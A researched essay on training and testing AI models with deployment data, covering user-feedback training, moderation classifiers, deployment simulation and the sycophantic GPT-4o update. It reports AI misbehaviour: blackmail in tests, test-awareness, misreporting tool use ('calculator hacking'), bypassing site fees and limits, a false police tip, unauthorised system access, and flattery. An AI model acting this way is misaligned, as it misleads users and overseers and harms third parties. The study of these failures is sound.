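To test whether realistic prompts mattered, Ouyang and colleagues also trained one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Against the model trained only on the contractors' example answers, the T0 model won 27% of the time and the FLAN model 30%. The better model was trained on about 13,000 examples, most of them answers to prompts that contractors had written.

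"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what users asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The result suggests that training examples should resemble what people ask for, but not that the prompts have to come from users. The contractors also wrote varied tasks, including some based on uses that applicants to OpenAI's waiting list had described. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts either, because the contractors' answers also differed from the public ones. Training another model without user prompts would help show how much they added.

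### Training from written principles

A developer can also replace most of the contractors' ratings. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), working at Anthropic, introduced a method in *Constitutional AI* that uses a short list of written principles:

1. A model that already tries to be helpful answers a harmful request.
2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it.
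3. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better.
5. These choices train a reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wi-fi. The model's first answer might explain how. The model would then criticise that answer for helping with an intrusion and write a revision that declines. No user has to rate anything. In the original experiment, people still wrote many of the harmful requests and contractors rated answers for helpfulness, but the model's own judgments replaced human ratings for harmlessness.

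OpenAI researchers took the idea further in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). They gave a model the text of the relevant safety rules, had it reason about them before answering, and used another model to keep only the examples that followed the rules well. They then trained the model on those examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall and apply them. People did not have to write the answers or the reasoning.

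With these methods, if the judging model misapplies a principle, training will pass the mistake on to the model being trained, just as a reward model reproduces the biases of the people it learned from. Written principles also give little help with situations that the people who wrote them didn't think of.

AI developers currently train models on data from a mix of sources. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its report on the model's training and safety tests, lists data from users who had opted in, public web pages, data from third parties, contractors' work and material made inside the company. We can't tell from this list how much the user data contributed to the model's alignment, if at all.

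A company can find and treat a problem without any users, as one well-known failure shows. In invented test scenarios, Claude models sometimes tried to blackmail people. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour came originally from web text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It says newer models no longer do it, but the reliability of that claim depends on the quality of its tests.

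### Searching real traffic for rare harms

Data from real use has been especially valuable for finding rare cases. OpenAI built a classifier to detect harmful text, such as threats or descriptions of self-harm, in users' prompts and its models' answers. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. If staff had labelled 10,000 random prompts, they would have found about four involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats.

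In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used an early version of the classifier to choose what people should label. They began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 pieces of text from the live service, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. Some were chosen at random, some because they had high scores for harm, and some because they had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

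The table's first two columns of figures show how often each kind of harm appeared in random samples and in samples chosen this way. The last three come from a separate experiment with larger training sets. They show the classifier's score on real traffic after training on about 90,000 public examples, after adding 69,000 synthetic ones, and after adding 60,000 labelled examples from production. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier catches most of the harmful text without flagging much harmless text.

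| Type of content | Random sample | Chosen sample | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violent | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
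| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

For the same amount of labelling, chosen examples yielded between 10 and 22 times as much harmful text as random ones. A set of 2,000 random examples would contain fewer than one hateful threat on average, compared with about 13 in a set of 2,000 chosen ones.

The method also depends on having a lot of traffic to choose from. At a rate of 0.03%, 500,000 pieces of text contain about 150 hateful threats. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would have one or two, and no selection method could find more. Large search engines have the same advantage with rare cases, and here it helps with safety.

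The production examples clearly improved the classifier, with the largest gain for self-harm. Markov and colleagues didn't compare training sets of equal size, so part of the gain may come from having 60,000 more labelled examples. The final test also used production traffic, which favours training data from the same place, but that is the right test for a company that wants to moderate its own service. Public examples were often short posts from Twitter or Wikipedia, while the text OpenAI received was usually much longer.

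OpenAI decided what counted as harmful by writing the categories and training people to apply them. Users' approval played no part. Synthetic data improved the classifier where there was little real material to start with, but a large amount of carelessly labelled synthetic text made it worse.

Others have used public chat logs in a similar way. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected tricks that real users had tried in order to get past chatbots' safety training, combined them into new attacks, and trained models to resist those attacks. Users who try to break a chatbot do so without pay, and they think of things its developers don't.

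Developers can also use logs to find failures that nobody has named in advance. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. The researchers used the change in mood only to choose which conversations to examine. Training ChatGPT to keep users cheerful might have taught it to avoid unwelcome facts. The search will miss any failure the user is happy with.

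### Testing a new model on old conversations

Models can tell when they are being tested with scenarios that developers wrote themselves, and this problem gets worse as models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor, but Anthropic withheld full results for its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, that the model often said it was in a test, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to a real situation.

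Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid this by testing on real conversations. They took chats with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut off everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test their forecasts. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

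The simulated conversations were realistic. When asked whether transcripts came from a test, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each ordinary test it was shown.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's older method, which uses difficult prompts that had already caused trouble in production. Among 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the older method in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody knows beforehand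 which ones they will be.

The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live set-up, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

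A developer that has only old logs can still use them to test its current model. A test requires only the user's side of the conversation and enough context to make it realistic, so chats with the previous model work well. But to train on users' reactions, the developer needs reactions to the current model.

Even public logs work to some extent. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't see the private conversations that provide the best evidence. An independent auditor can use public logs to run a rougher version of the same test,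 but the companies with the most users can check their own models' everyday behaviour better than anyone else can.

The private logs have gaps too. The main study left out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so its forecasts apply to ordinary chat. An AI system can probably do more damage in other settings.

### The case for learning by releasing

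OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases models in steps, watches how people use them, fixes what goes wrong and applies what it has learned to the next release. The argument is that nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose system, so a developer that holds back its models will miss problems and then face them all at once when the models are more powerful. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its tests will sometimes "lag behind what we learn in practice", particularly on subtle matters such as changes in tone.

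The moderation results support this argument. So does the GPT-4o update, which passed the company's tests but had a problem that became obvious within days of release. The argument is strongest for failures that are common, quick to appear, visible to the user and easy to reverse. Many of the failures that worry alignment researchers have none of these properties.

Take rarity. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

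1 − (1 − p)^n.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. After release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. The logs would record them, but someone would still have to find them. The researchers suggest testing more heavily on the kinds of conversation where trouble is likely and then correcting the estimate, much as the moderation team chose what to label. This won't help if the failure involves a new ability that people never used in the old conversations.

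Feedback can also be delayed. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for twenty years, and the log will record that they were satisfied. The model conceals other failures. A user who sees a plausible answer has no reason to suspect calculator hacking. The checking model detected it with access to the tested model's private reasoning, which users and outside auditors don't normally see in full.

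People also can't accurately rate answers they can't check. Like Kongsilp's simulated customers, they may sincerely thank an assistant for a legal argument or medical explanation that is wrong. They may even prefer a harmful answer, as Anthropic found when it studied conversations that could weaken people's control over their own lives. More feedback of this kind gives a developer a more precise measure of how convincing its model is.

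Finally, some failures are too serious for developers to rely on fixing them after release. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, retraining it can't undo the harm. Releasing the model to fewer people makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens. OpenAI accepts this in practice, since it checks models that might have such dangerous capabilities before releasing them. It argues for learning from use because those checks miss some problems, which supports combining the two but doesn't justify releasing a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

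### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended actions Claude took on other people's websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

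In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. They came from its own tests and its staff's use of Claude, so they aren't evidence of how often customers encounter such behaviour. But they show what contact with the real world can reveal. A test with an invented police website might also have caught the false tip, though someone would have had to think of building one.

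They also show a limit of user feedback. The people affected ran the websites and had no way to rate Claude's responses. Someone who asked Claude for a dataset might be delighted to get it without knowing that Claude had bypassed a fee. Training on that person's satisfaction would reward the behaviour Anthropic was trying to prevent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on four occasions during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January.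 Anthropic found these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The record of the January incident had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it, even though Anthropic was actively looking for such things. Collecting more transcripts would not have helped, because Anthropic needed to know which ones to read.

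Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic. Williams and colleagues faced the same tradeoff when they tried to forecast how a coding agent would behave. They had another model invent the response to each command, because an unreleased model that acts on live systems can cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

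At first the simulated runs weren't very convincing. When GPT-5.4 was given a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and a read-only connection to network services. Three of those four aids came from records of the company's own staff using the agent. The simulation kept the new model away from live systems, but it needed detailed records of an earlier model working on real tasks.

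## How did user ratings help make GPT-4o sycophantic?

OpenAI has admitted that it trained the April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then released it because the users who tried it liked it, although some of its own testers had doubts. But OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, and its published accounts don't include a test showing how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

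According to OpenAI, the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

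### From the first tests to the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these finalists on some of its users. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

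HH also did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so they could easily miss a model that praised an ordinary person's bad idea. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

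Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff saw the problem before launch. The company says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too extravagant in its praise, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that account is right, staff had identified the fault and the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

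OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining right away. By Sunday the company had concluded the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

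OpenAI published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May. The short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI trained its models to apply the Model Spec.

The longer post says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made the problem worse in some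 cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How a modest reward can change most answers

OpenAI's posts give no formula or weights, but a standard model of reinforcement learning shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

r = r_primary + w·r_user,

where r_primary is the main reward, r_user is the reward based on users' ratings, and w is the weight on the ratings. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from π_ref, the version it started from. If a constant β sets the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

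π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β).

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward changes the probabilities.

Here is an invented example. Someone tells a chatbot that they plan to quit their job and sell candles, and asks what it thinks. A candid answer points out that they have no savings, while an agreeable one praises their courage. The agreeable answer scores 0.4 lower on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on the user reward. Both answers start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. After training, the odds of the agreeable answer against the candid one are

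exp((−0.4 + 0.3w)/0.1) = exp(3w − 4).

| Weight on user ratings (w) | Agreeable answer's lead in total reward | Odds against the candid answer | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 2 | +0.2 | 7.4 | 88% |

Raising w from 1 to 2 increases the agreeable answer's share of replies from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, even though people's opinions of the two answers stay the same. The total reward shifts only from slightly favouring candour to slightly favouring agreement, but the exponential turns this into a large change in behaviour.

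Weakening the primary reward has a similar effect. With w = 1, halving the primary reward cuts the agreeable answer's disadvantage on that reward from 0.4 to 0.2. The agreeable answer then leads by 0.1 overall, and its odds rise from 0.37 to 2.7. So the ratings could have become too influential even if OpenAI gave them a fairly small weight.

The formula also shows why testing each change separately can be misleading. Suppose new training data makes the agreeable answer three times as likely before reinforcement learning begins. With the new data but no user reward, the agreeable answer would make up only about 5% of replies after training. With the user reward at w = 1 but without the new data, it would make up 27%. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would therefore see a mostly candid model both times. With both changes, the odds of the agreeable answer are 3 × 0.37, or about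 1.1, so it becomes the more common answer.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and a chatbot has many more than two possible answers. The example shows that OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but we can't infer from it what weight the company used.

### Millions of choices a day

The thumbs reward was new in April, but OpenAI had apparently been training GPT-4o on users' preferences for some time. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that much of the model's popularity came from training on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

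Users liked the results, but early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because the model was so popular, even though some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

These claims come from unnamed people involved in the training, and the article gives no test scores. Even so, they resemble the results of Cohere's experiment, in which Chatbot Arena data helped a model on requests from the same site but not on academic questions. They also fit DeepSeek's experience, since R1 learned most of its mathematics from checkable answers. Tests of science and reasoning would miss some real improvements, such as clearer emails or better advice. But if the report is right, an enormous amount of interaction data increased the model's popularity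 much more than its ability to reason.

The report also says that relying on user feedback significantly raised engagement, measured by the number of people using ChatGPT each day. That number is weaker evidence than an A/B test because many other things affect it. For example, OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* credits the company's record user numbers to investment in computing power, research, products and ways of making money. The employees' account of HH is more informative because it compares versions that different users tried during the same period.

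### How much blame do the ratings deserve?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That conclusion is much more definite than the early assessment OpenAI published in May. Further investigation may have confirmed the company's suspicion, or the explanation may have become simpler as people retold it over the next six months.

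The rollback can't show how much each change contributed to the sycophancy because it removed them all together. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would need to train HH again without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same and measure how sycophantic the two versions were. It would then need to repeat the comparison for the memory changes and the newer data. Because the changes can strengthen each other's effects, it would also need to test some combinations.

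OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, because an older one would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. So the reward added in April can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. User data may still have contributed, since OpenAI had probably trained GG on users' choices as well.

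We can be more confident about how OpenAI chose the version to release. Its A/B tests favoured HH, and the company says it launched the update because of positive signals from users. Whatever made HH sycophantic, user approval helped it beat the other finalists. Choosing among a handful of versions doesn't make any of them more flattering, but it can lead a company to release a flattering one to all its users.

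It is less clear why a version that won the A/B tests caused an outcry. Users may enjoy praise at first but tire of it after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. The people who complained publicly, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, may also have been unlike the average user, who may well have continued to like HH. In that case, OpenAI withdrew a popular model because it accepted the critics' argument that the model was bad for people, and a larger or longer A/B test might not have changed the result.

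Users' complaints were also interaction data, and when OpenAI reviewed feedback over the weekend after the launch, it saw within two days what its tests had missed. Thumbs-up ratings had reinforced flattering answers during training, but users who wrote complaints could explain what was wrong with the flattery.

The reported training signals for GPT-4o were ratings and choices between answers, while OpenAI used return visits to help compare finished versions. There is no published account of OpenAI rewarding the model directly for bringing people back. The episode is decent evidence that training on approval can contribute to flattery, and that a flattering model can attract more repeat use. It isn't proof that OpenAI intended to train a model to seek engagement, and we can't tell from a single case how often preference training has this effect.

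It is also weak evidence about serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases justify concern, but some of the people might have had a crisis without the chatbot. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions.

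### OpenAI's position on engagement

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't want to hold people's attention. It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company does monitor how often people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

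This argument has some merit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of video platforms, people keep watching on impulse but decide more reflectively whether to return, so return visits are a better sign of welfare than long sessions. OpenAI also points out that people who get real help are more likely to pay for a subscription over the long term. But HH won on daily return visits too. People may return out of habit or because they enjoy the praise, and during a short test they have little time to find out that the advice was bad.

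In early 2023, Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial because colleagues used to judging research demonstrations didn't see why the number of users mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

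After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception and personality, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgments. Had OpenAI followed that rule earlier, the Model Behavior team's doubts would have been much more likely to stop the launch of HH. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before release, and promised to describe known limitations when announcing even small updates.

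OpenAI didn't say in any of the three posts whether it had removed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reduced its weight or combined it with something else. In the first post, it said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, which may help some heavy users but doesn't change what the model learns from ratings.

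### From "Code Orange" to "code red"

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" and that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

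Altman went further on 1 December with a "code red" memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delays to other projects, including AI agents and advertising. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They also report that OpenAI thought it had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now use it to raise engagement.

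"Better use" might have meant giving ratings more weight in training, filtering out ratings that rewarded flattery, or studying complaints more carefully. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, which suggests that winning users' votes was at least part of the aim. Flattery could win a model votes on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for the same reasons as in ChatGPT's own comparisons.

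### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT immediately. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep the older model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April.

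Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people a day. The second announcement set off more protests. One user wrote on X that other models only said "I love you", while GPT-4o "made me feel it". During a live podcast interview with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Some users tried to recreate the chatbot through the API, where the model was still available.

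The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have liked to keep the model. It was no longer the default, and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, so most users couldn't choose it. But the protests don't show that people wanted the April update, which had been gone for months. Some users told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and also needed more time to move creative work to another model.

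The strength of users' attachment also doesn't show whether the model was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Ratings and return visits don't distinguish between these two cases.

OpenAI says that the protesters' comments "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was again using feedback from deployment, but this time it drew on users' explanations of what they missed and not only on counts of their clicks. A warmth setting lets one person have a friendly chatbot without making everyone else's equally effusive, though it can't stop a person from choosing a style that is bad for them.

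### Sycophancy as legal evidence

US state officials have since begun to investigate whether OpenAI designed its models to keep people using them. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a group of states. The subpoena requested documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). It also covered sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Internal comparisons of HH with other versions would be especially useful because they could show how much the user reward changed the model's behaviour and whether staff knew this before the launch.

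Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. These allegations go further than the public evidence on GPT-4o. That evidence shows that OpenAI valued users' approval and return visits, which helped make the model sycophantic, but not that OpenAI wanted the sycophancy.

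OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on the chatbot, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That average is reassuring about typical use, but a small group could still be spending hours a day talking to a model that agrees with them.

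## Does training on user feedback generally produce engagement-seeking models?

The lawsuits against OpenAI conflate three claims about user feedback: that users reward agreement, that training on their judgments makes a model more agreeable, and, most seriously, that the model comes to pursue engagement itself, choosing whatever keeps people talking or brings them back. Users could reward flattery without training making the model flatter them, and a model could flatter people without doing anything else to hold their attention. There is good evidence that users often reward agreement, mixed evidence that training on their feedback makes models more agreeable, and very little evidence from real products that models come to pursue engagement.

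### Do users reward agreement?

People do seem to like a chatbot that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

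The table shows how sycophantic replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, with the relative change in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
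| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither changing the reply's tone nor telling people that a human had written it significantly affected these judgments. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher, both for imagined disputes and in live chat.

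The harm to people's judgment is clearest in the imagined disputes, where their views could at least be compared with a crowd's verdict. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so the people who left feeling more in the right may sometimes have been correct. The wish to return was measured only by a survey question after one session. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, is better evidence on that point because users did come back more often, although HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery.

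Anthropic searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for a broader problem, which *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, declared a user's partner abusive, or wrote series of romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

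Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
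| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. The risk varies by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

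These rates are rough. Opus's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a moderate case that it called severe would count as a match. And the researchers measured only potential harm, since they could rarely see what people did after the conversation.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They drew about 43,000 from each full month. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole sample and to a higher share of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned beliefs, values or actions. The researchers plot this gap but don't state its size in the text. It can't be more than about 20 points, since the baseline is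 already near 80%.

Part of the gap could come from timing. The thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to nearly 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. If all the flagged conversations dated from June 2025 or later, timing alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, but they don't report a comparison of conversations from the same month.

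Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated Claude if it had pushed back. Users often asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and requests for a script to send. So the ratings are decent evidence that users don't give this behaviour lower ratings, but weaker evidence that the behaviour causes the higher ones.

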